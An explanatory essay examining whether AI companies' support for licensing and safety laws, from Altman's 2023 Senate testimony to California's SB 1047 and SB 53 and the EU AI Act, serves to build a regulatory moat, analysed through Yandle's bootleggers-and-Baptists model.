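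Altman also declined to support a rule that might have benefited OpenAI. An open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Hawley asked whether he would support one. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause. A pause would have kept competitors from training a system more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and it would have had little effect on OpenAI if its plans were as he described them. But it would also have given competitors time to catch up to GPT-4, so his refusal is weak evidence about whether he was acting in OpenAI's interest.

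### What defenders leave out

Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman answered that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether other people were qualified, and Altman said OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations. Altman made this offer in response to a question, but regulatory capture could easily begin with the leading company suggesting who should run the agency that licenses it.

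Senator Cory Booker worried that a few companies would control the technology. Altman expected only a small number to be able to build the most advanced models, because of the resources required, and he saw both benefits and dangers in that. He said the benefit was that the government would have fewer developers to watch closely, but that there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice. The safety argument is reasonable, since ten companies are easier to inspect than a thousand. It is also an argument for a concentrated market, and Altman led a company that expected to be one of the few developers in it.

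While explaining his objection to a pause, Altman also said that OpenAI wanted to "build on" the standards it had developed and used for GPT-4, a remark that gets less attention. The company had spent more than six months testing that model before releasing it. A law based on OpenAI's own procedures would have cost OpenAI little extra, while a competitor that worked differently would have had to change its procedures. Such a law would have come fairly close to the technology standards on Yandle's list of clues.

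Altman was also much vaguer about liability than about licences. Hawley said that federal agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Altman seemed unsure what this would change and asked whether people couldn't already sue, though he said clearer laws would "definitely" be a good thing. Earlier he had told Durbin that companies bore a lot of responsibility, that users did too, and that he did not yet know the right answer. One would expect a bootlegger to be vague here, since liability tends to hurt incumbents. But Altman did not oppose liability, and he told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

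Altman's written testimony was less definite than his answers at the hearing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Registration alone would satisfy that request, and it would do almost nothing to keep a competitor out, because a company would only have to tell the government what it was doing. Altman therefore made the strongest form of the request in the hearing room, partly in reply to Graham's leading questions. Kennedy's question was open, however, and Altman put the licensing agency first on his list.

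### IBM and Gary Marcus

IBM's Montgomery instead asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules on particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, rather than rules on the technology itself. When Graham asked whether the country should have a new agency, she said she did not think so. She said existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on current harms. She accepted that some AI tools might need a licence. Later, when Booker put the question more gently, she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency as well.

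IBM also had a plausible commercial reason for its position. It sold AI to other businesses, and rules on uses would put many of the duties on whoever deployed a system, often a customer, while licensing models would put them on the developer. The two companies that testified disagreed about whether to license models or regulate uses, which was the main question at the hearing, so it is hard to say what "the AI industry" wanted from Congress in 2023.

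Marcus, who was not speaking for a company, fits the Baptist's role best of the three witnesses. He supported licences and an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them. He also wanted more money for safety research and a safety review before anyone released a product to 100 million people, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs.

He was also the witness who warned of regulatory capture, which he described as a law that looks like action but achieves little except to "keep out the little players" who cannot bear the burden. Blumenthal also warned that rules can help large companies get larger, and that a new agency would be no match for the companies without enough money and scientific expertise.

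Marcus also told the subcommittee that Altman's sincerity about the risks was obvious in person in a way that television did not convey. Blumenthal, who had heard many industries favour rules in general and then oppose every actual rule, thought the witnesses' willingness to take part was genuine. These are impressions of people's manner, so they are weak evidence.

### Altman's stake in OpenAI

Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. If he owned none of the company, he had little direct financial reason to want it protected from competitors.

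That answer was incomplete. In December 2024 Altman told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had a very small stake in OpenAI through an old fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and had previously held another through a fund of the venture capital firm Sequoia. He said the amount was insignificant to him, which is plausible because he was already very rich from other investments.

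In his written testimony in 2023, Altman presented OpenAI's structure as a safeguard, because a non-profit controlled the business and binding commitments capped the profits of investors and employees. OpenAI removed those caps when it restructured in October 2025, but the non-profit kept control. Altman received no shares in the restructuring.

Sam Altman's personal holdings are only part of the question. A chief executive may want his company to win for reasons unrelated to his own shares. OpenAI also had investors and employees who would gain if it kept its lead, including Microsoft, which had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023.

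### Microsoft's licences and the extinction statement

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It wanted a new agency to license the development of the most capable models, and it wanted licences for the data centres that run them. Microsoft owned many such data centres and rented them out, so the second requirement would have applied to its own business, but it would have been one of the few companies that could comply easily. A smaller cloud provider might have lost the chance to host the most valuable models.

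On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

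The signatories resemble a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists because they include both executives and professors. But the statement proposed no law, so a bootlegger had no details to influence. At most, it could have helped the companies indirectly by making politicians more willing to pass some safety law later. The statement is better evidence of what the executives were prepared to say publicly about their own products than of which rules they wanted.

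### *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July, a paper called *Frontier AI Regulation* gave the details. It defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It argued that these models needed special treatment because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and models can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly by licensing the development or deployment of frontier models.

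The paper had 24 authors. Several worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others for universities and think tanks, including the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. According to a note, being an author did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer.

Company employees therefore helped write one of the most detailed early arguments for licensing frontier models, at a time when few people outside the companies had hands-on experience with such models. That gave their employers an early chance to influence the terms of the debate, but the author list does not show that the companies controlled the result. Anton Korinek, one of the lead authors, joined Vipra later that year in warning about industry lobbying, and the paper discussed regulatory capture as a risk of its proposals.

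### Amodei's testimony in July

Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July, with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Amodei focused on biological weapons. Anthropic had studied the subject with biosecurity experts for six months and found that existing models could fill in some of the missing steps in producing such weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two or three years.

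He made three recommendations. The United States should secure the supply chain for AI, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on companies' servers. New models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and by the government's national security experts. And Congress should pay for research into testing, because nobody yet knew how to do it well. He said regulation would be a "rubber stamp" without good measurement.

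Amodei's three requests did not include licences. He also said that he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created a new agency or extended the powers of existing ones, as long as it acted quickly. His position was still closer to Altman's than this suggests, because a compulsory test that a model must pass before release works much like a licence to release it. Amodei himself described the idea as "basically prior restraint". He did not ask Congress to require a permit to train a model, which is the form of licensing most useful to an incumbent.

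The two professors, neither of whom ran a frontier company, asked for a higher barrier than the witness who did. Bengio asked for licences for the people and organisations developing AI, and Russell supported both licensing and a national agency. The bootleggers and Baptists model would lead one to expect such supporters even if licensing were only an incumbent's scheme.

Amodei also had a commercial interest in restrictions on open-weight models, because Anthropic did not publish its own models' weights. He thought that the open models released so far posed limited risks and that open source was good for most of science. He worried about larger ones, because a developer that has published a model can no longer monitor its use, change it or cut off a dangerous user. He wanted the people who favoured releasing such models to solve that problem. Bengio, a long-standing advocate of open source,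 shared the concern and suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his argument, but it can't fully explain a view that Bengio shared.

A similar overlap arose when Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's reliance on graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, a standard Anthropic already met. But he declined to criticise the other company, and said it mattered more that regulators could revise the tests as they learned which ones worked.

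### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal listed a licensing regime among his possible rules when he opened the July hearing. In September he and Hawley published a framework for legislation under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to prevent capture.

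The framework was close to what Altman had requested, but less convenient for OpenAI. It covered models at GPT-4's level, whereas Altman had told Hirono that licences were for later systems. It also let people harmed by AI sue the companies and ruled out protection under Section 230. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, still welcomed the framework when he testified to the subcommittee that month.

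The framework was an outline, not a bill, and Congress never turned it into law. Congress also did not pass a narrower bill that Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced before the July hearing to make clear that Section 230 does not protect generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. The subcommittee was still taking evidence in September 2024, when its witnesses included former employees of OpenAI and Google (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

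In 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced another bill that would have required developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deploying them. By then Altman had changed his position. According to Tech Policy Press, he told a different Senate committee in May 2025 that even having a federal institute set AI standards was unnecessary, though it could be helpful. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law requiring a licence to train or release an AI model.

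## Who accused the companies of building a moat, and how good is the argument?

Since 2023, investors, economists, rival researchers and political commentators have accused AI leaders of asking for safety laws in order to build a *moat*, a lasting barrier that protects a company from competitors. These critics often treat three different claims as one: that the leaders don't believe their own warnings, that they believe the warnings but choose rules that suit their companies, and that the rules would help their companies whatever the leaders intend.

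Competition in the AI market makes the charge plausible. On 4 May 2023, twelve days before Altman testified to the Senate, a Google researcher's memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" was leaked online. The researcher argued that outsiders building on open-weight models, especially Meta's LLaMA, were catching up with both companies at a tiny fraction of the cost. This was one employee's opinion, not Google's policy. But a company that can't keep competitors out with better technology has more reason to want a law that does. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar point with later figures. It cites research in which five or six companies took turns in the lead with another ten close behind, and it estimates that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

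### Andreessen, Ng, LeCun and Yandle

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), three weeks after Altman's testimony. He described the AI Baptists as true believers who would pass a polygraph test, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by start-ups and open source.

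Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. Reformers had wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, and by 2023 those banks were much larger. The reformers did not get what they wanted, but the growth doesn't show that the Act protected the banks, because large American banks had been growing for decades before it passed.

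Andreessen repeated the charge on his firm's podcast that July, saying that big companies wanted a market in which an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers" and have to work through endless compliance checklists. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, reports that the firm declined to say which companies he meant. The compliance estimates for frontier developers suggest that lawyers and checklists would be a weak barrier to a serious rival. A licence requirement would be a much stronger barrier, because an agency could refuse to grant the licence.

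Two well-known AI researchers also made the accusation in October 2023. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to shut down competition, VentureBeat reported. He wrote in his newsletter that his greatest fear was that lobbyists would use overhyped risks, such as human extinction, to win rules that suppressed open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of attempting regulatory capture, but he would not call them liars. He thought some were genuinely worried but wrong, and that an "unwarranted superiority complex" led them to think AI was safe only in their hands.

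Yandle's own version is milder than any of these. In his Reason article *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he said that Altman's call for regulation "may well be altruistic", though nobody can know. He thought it also showed that Altman was a potential bootlegger, because a company that helps set the standards for everyone else has a first-mover advantage.

Yandle was more worried about how the rules would be made than about the licence itself. He described older regulation as a process of long studies and hearings that ended in fixed rules. He expected AI regulation to be a permanent conversation between companies, officials and campaigners, with shared "sandboxes" in which companies test products alongside regulators. Companies could then learn what their competitors were developing while the government looked on, and radically new products might never appear. He expected the major new developments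 to come instead from countries and firms that refused to take part.

### Sacks and the 2026 accusations

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused one company, Anthropic. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

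Sacks had left the post by the following summer but kept up the accusation. In August 2026 he said that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that the argument started when the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's claim is hearsay, and even if true it would be evidence of Amodei's ambitions more than of the purpose of any law he supported.

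The accusation became partisan in September. Mollie Hemingway of the Federalist, a conservative magazine, said on Fox News that the top companies wanted regulation to keep smaller ones from rising. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, quotes her as saying that the "six or seven top AI oligarchs" were all aligned with the Democrats and wanted control, including the power to censor, after Trump leaves office. Her description is hard to reconcile with Elon Musk, who runs a leading AI company and spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, preferred a different word, arguing that big business has no need to capture rules it fathered.

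Writers on the left distrusted the same companies but wanted more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, the technology writer Brian Merchant dismissed Anthropic's proposed federal bill as a bad joke. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico's description of the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

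Both sides call this capture, but Sacks and Hemingway expect strict rules that competitors can't meet, while Merchant expects lenient rules that Anthropic can meet without changing much. If Merchant is right about the bill, that counts against Sacks's version, because a law that almost never stops a model would do little to keep competitors out.

### Do the leaders believe their own warnings?

The warnings would be lies only if the leaders privately thought the danger was small. They would also have to expect the resulting rules to help their companies more than the warnings hurt them, or the lie would make no commercial sense.

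Geoffrey Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, which makes it unlikely that he was acting on Google's behalf. Bengio, who worked at a university, wrote that the risks were keeping him up at night. VentureBeat noted that the two had just joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The companies accused of stoking the fear would have had to pay for much of that. So the companies did not invent the fear, but Hinton's and Bengio's sincerity is little evidence that Altman or Amodei is sincere.

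Hassabis told CNBC that Google DeepMind, which he leads, was not trying to achieve regulatory capture. He thought it was important to start discussing how to regulate superintelligent AI before it arrived. His statements don't settle whether the accusation is true, because an executive who was seeking regulatory capture would say the same thing.

In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no frontier AI company to protect then, so the post is good evidence that he believed the warning at the time. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, and he may already have believed the warning less when he testified in the Senate.

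If talk of extinction were a strategy of the large technology companies, one would expect their chief executives to use it. Most of them did the opposite:

- Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI showing up, or showing up fast.
- Mark Zuckerberg, when an interviewer asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".
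- Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

Musk was the main exception. Sundar Pichai of Google mentioned the possibility of losing control of AI but did not campaign on it.

This is strong evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders did give the warnings, because the other companies had different commercial interests. Nvidia profits from everyone's training runs, and Meta was publishing its models' weights. Microsoft asked for licences in May 2023, only weeks before Nadella said he was not worried, so a company can evidently ask for licensing without predicting extinction.

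Baker complained that Amodei had helped to turn the public against AI, and that this hostility had strengthened local opposition to data centres. If he was right, Amodei's warnings were damaging his own business. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, observes that Amodei and Altman had both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public, as one would expect if frightening people were bad for business. Amodei denied causing the hostility. He blamed a long-standing distrust of companies and governments, and said that advertising would not cure it.

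Hemingway said of Amodei that "if he really believes these things, he has complete control", because he runs the company and could stop. But he controls only one company, and stopping alone would give business to its rivals, as in the earlier example of two firms that both rush. Whether or not a leader believed the warnings, he could refuse to stop alone and still want a law that stopped everyone, so his refusal doesn't show whether he believes them.

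*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure in September 2026 set off new calls for regulation. Proving that would take evidence such as messages or witnesses, not just the fact that the resignation was useful to people who wanted regulation.

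### Do they choose rules that suit them?

A leader can fully believe a warning and still prefer the remedy that costs his company least. To show that a leader did this, a critic would have to find two rules that deal with the danger about equally well and show that the company backed the one that was better for business. Yandle's scrubber case met that standard, because burning low-sulphur coal would also have cleaned the air.

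A developer who sincerely thinks that only careful companies should build powerful AI, and that his own is one of them, will arrive at rules that favour it without any cynicism. LeCun's remark about a superiority complex fits this case. The New Republic similarly argued in June 2026 that, "genuine or not", the talk of awe-inspiring machines lets Amodei and Altman present themselves as the only people who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. That could give them influence over how the rules are drafted even if they asked for nothing in particular.

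Anthropic's reply to Sacks mainly addressed this claim. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that California's 2025 law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted smaller companies. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

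As with Altman's exemptions in 2023, this answers the charge about start-ups in general better than the charge about rivals that train competing models.

Amodei gave a fuller reply on X in August 2026, writing that people in Silicon Valley tend to equate regulation with regulatory capture, while many people elsewhere think of it as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple because the result depends on what the regulation requires. He said Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, such as government tests that are more rigorous for frontier models than for models further behind.

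That example is better than the one about start-ups. If the leader has to pass harder tests than a company six months behind it, the close follower gains, and that is the rival a moat is supposed to stop. But this advantage lasts only if the government keeps raising the threshold for the harder tests as models improve. If the threshold is fixed, the leader reaches it first and learns how to pass, and its competitors then have to pass the same tests with less money and experience.

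In the same post Amodei supported Hassabis's idea of a body like FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. An AI version might be quicker and more expert than a government agency, but the AI companies would be paying their own regulator, so a critic looking for rules that suit them could reasonably start with this proposal.

The lobbying records and the bills are better evidence of what the companies chose than Amodei's own description of what Anthropic tries to do.

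### Would the rules help them whatever they intend?

For this claim to be true, the rule must apply to the rivals that matter and burden them considerably more than the leader, and the leader must gain more from this than it loses through its own costs and delays. The claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it is the closest of the three to Yandle's theory.

The R Street Institute gives the fairest version of the argument. It accepts that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and that companies may join them out of shared concern. But it argues that the results are the same as if industry had lobbied for favourable laws, because compliance costs fall hardest on smaller firms and newcomers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies the argument to Anthropic and concludes that stronger regulation would probably entrench the company and undermine its competitors.

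The R Street Institute's conclusion is too general. Requiring a licence before training would probably have that effect, but a law that exempts smaller companies can have the opposite effect, as in the two-firm model.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, answered Sacks by comparing AI to the restaurant business. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can exist together. But opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a frontier model, and new restaurants don't face slower inspections because a rival chain helped write the test. Kahn's other example, the car industry, is closer because it has high fixed costs and fairly few producers, though he says regulation is not the main reason for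 that concentration. Amodei similarly thinks the cost of computing power concentrates the AI market with or without a law.

Regulation can also hurt the company that asked for it. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The following month, Decker (2026) argued in *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* that Anthropic's own lobbying for regulation and export controls had triggered heavy-handed restrictions. If so, Anthropic persuaded the government that AI was dangerous but couldn't control how the government responded. The episode shows that asking for regulation is a risky way to get a moat, though Anthropic may still have been hoping for one.

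### The accusers' own interests

Most of the accusers would lose money if the government restricted open-weight models or start-ups. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was then publishing its models' weights. Masnick (2026) argues in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* that the board seat discredits Andreessen's claim to speak for "little tech". LeCun worked for Meta, Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and Sacks and Baker are investors. Some opponents of safety laws have since funded political campaigns.

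The accusers' interests are mixed. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Andreessen Horowitz was among the firms buying shares in OpenAI, so a moat around OpenAI would have benefited Andreessen too.

The critics' interests don't refute their argument. Whether a licence would keep out start-ups depends on its terms, whoever makes the argument. Interests matter more when others can't check a claim, such as Baker's report of what Amodei said in private. The same applies to the AI companies. A critic who dismisses Amodei's argument because Anthropic might profit from it would have to dismiss Andreessen's for the same reason, and would then have no argument left about the law.

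Andreessen himself accepted that questioning people's motives was not enough, and went on to argue that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals. A law that mainly protects incumbents has no justification if he is right about the danger, but if he is wrong, the country may need the law even though somebody profits.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A licensed AI company would be more like a bar with a rare permit to open on Sundays than a literal bootlegger. A bootlegger profits by ignoring the law that closes his competitors, but the company would have to obey the rules, pay for the tests and wait for approval, and it could lose its licence.

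Yandle uses "bootlegger" broadly enough to include businesses that profit legally from a rule, as the eastern coal producers and the Arkansas liquor stores did. But the main burden of those rules fell on others, namely power plants in the coal case and would-be competitors in the liquor case. An AI company that asks for licensing would be taking on a burden itself.

The closest thing to a real bootlegger in AI would be a developer beyond the law's reach, such as a foreign lab whose models people still download. Sacks predicted that an American agency would handicap the United States relative to China, which would not adopt the same constraints. In that case Chinese labs would get some of the profit from the law, and Anthropic would be like the bar that had to close. Both of his charges could be true, with Anthropic protected at home and weaker abroad, but its weakness abroad would make the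 moat less valuable.

The model also treats bootleggers and Baptists as separate groups, but critics accuse AI leaders of belonging to both. Andreessen also blurred the distinction by counting paid safety researchers as bootleggers. The scholar Alan Jacobs, in his notes on Andreessen's essay, objected that one of its examples of people "paid to attack AI" linked to work by Stanford researchers who had found many benefits as well as some dangers. A salary alone can't make someone a bootlegger, because Baptist ministers are paid too, and counting them as bootleggers would erase the model's distinction.

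The separation between Baptists and bootleggers matters because a church that gains nothing from a Sunday closing law is a more credible supporter of it than a liquor dealer. When Altman makes the moral argument while running a company that would hold one of the licences, a senator has good reason to discount what he says. Smith and Yandle's covert mode covers a bootlegger who uses Baptist language insincerely, but not one who believes it. A sincere executive with a commercial interest still needs people like Hinton and Bengio to make his case credible, and they would make the same case without him.

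## What did the companies do when binding bills were on the table?

Companies can support regulation in speeches without committing to much, but when they lobby on a bill they have to reveal which thresholds, deadlines and penalties they can accept. Since 2022 the leading developers have faced a European law, several American state bills and a series of federal proposals.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and designed it mainly to regulate how AI is used. Most of its duties would apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning those for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing. Member states and the European Parliament then had to decide what to do about general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything.

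In September 2022, eight months before Altman testified to the Senate, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper about the EU's AI Act. TIME obtained the paper and published it the following June. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also asked legislators to drop an amendment that could have put systems producing convincingly human text or images in the high-risk class. It told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, reported in early 2023 that Google and Microsoft had tried to move the Act's duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that deploy them.

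On 24 May 2023, eight days after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because Altman had told Senator Hirono that licences were for later systems, and the European bill would have covered the ones OpenAI was already selling. A less kind description is that he wanted strict rules only for products that did not exist yet.

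The last serious attempt to weaken the Act came from European developers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies building foundation models should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, had lobbied against binding rules on the models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate applications. Cédric O, an adviser and lobbyist for Mistral, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022.

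The governments got only part of what they wanted. Under the final text, a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need a permit to release a model, but the Commission can later restrict or recall it.

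According to the theory of raising rivals' costs, established companies should support rules that they can afford more easily than challengers can, and challengers should oppose them. Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed such rules, as the theory predicts, but the established American companies also lobbied for lighter duties.

### The code of practice

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can more easily show that it complies with the law. The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it commit to writing a safety framework and a report on each model's risks.

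OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though Google warned that the code and the AI Act could slow Europe's development of AI. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

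Signing added little burden for most of these companies, because the Act bound them anyway and several already had safety frameworks. Meta's refusal was consistent with its earlier conduct, since it had never called for licensing.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first American bill to force AI developers to take sides. In its final form, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report incidents. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers. A separate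 campaign coalition sponsored the bill, and the companies did not write it.

Anthropic replied in July with a letter offering support if Wiener amended the bill. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed standards before harm occurred, and it opposed the new agency the bill would have created. In August Wiener dropped the agency, removed the criminal penalties for perjury and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

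OpenAI sent its own letter the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Wiener replied that the letter contained no criticism of any specific provision, and that leaving California would not exempt a company because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

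Google and Meta also objected. Meta's main complaint was that developers of open-weight models could be liable for what other people did with them. That liability would probably fall hardest on companies that, like Meta, published their weights. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of start-ups. The bill did not directly cover models that cost less than $100 million to train, but many start-ups build on open-weight models that a larger company paid to train.

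Musk took the opposite side, saying the decision was a "tough call" but California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading developers also signed a letter of support, some of them against their employers' position.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting.

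OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though the bill did not require a licence and was in that respect milder than what Altman had requested fifteen months earlier. OpenAI could reply that it had always wanted federal rules, and a company can fairly prefer one national law to many local ones. That reply became weaker the following spring, when Altman had the chance to ask Congress for federal rules.

### Altman returns to the Senate

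In 2023 the first reform Altman listed was an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI software would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, The Washington Post reported. He asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch", and said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules.

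He might say that the two statements concern different things, since the licence he proposed in 2023 was only for future systems and a general approval process could cover far more. But he had also told Senator Kennedy that a model should have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before anyone could deploy it. To enforce that, a government would probably need some form of approval before release.

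By then, the Trump administration was hostile to AI regulation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open-weight model in January that came close to OpenAI's best. A barrier to competitors would have been worth more to OpenAI with rivals so close, yet Altman stopped asking for licensing at this point. However, an American licence would not have stopped DeepSeek and might have delayed OpenAI.

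### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mostly on disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote.

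Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. It also argued that the leading developers already published safety frameworks like those the bill required, and that a legal duty would stop them from cutting back as competition increased. That argument resembles the case of two firms that both rush unless a rule restrains them. But Anthropic was also endorsing something it already did, so the law would probably cost it little.

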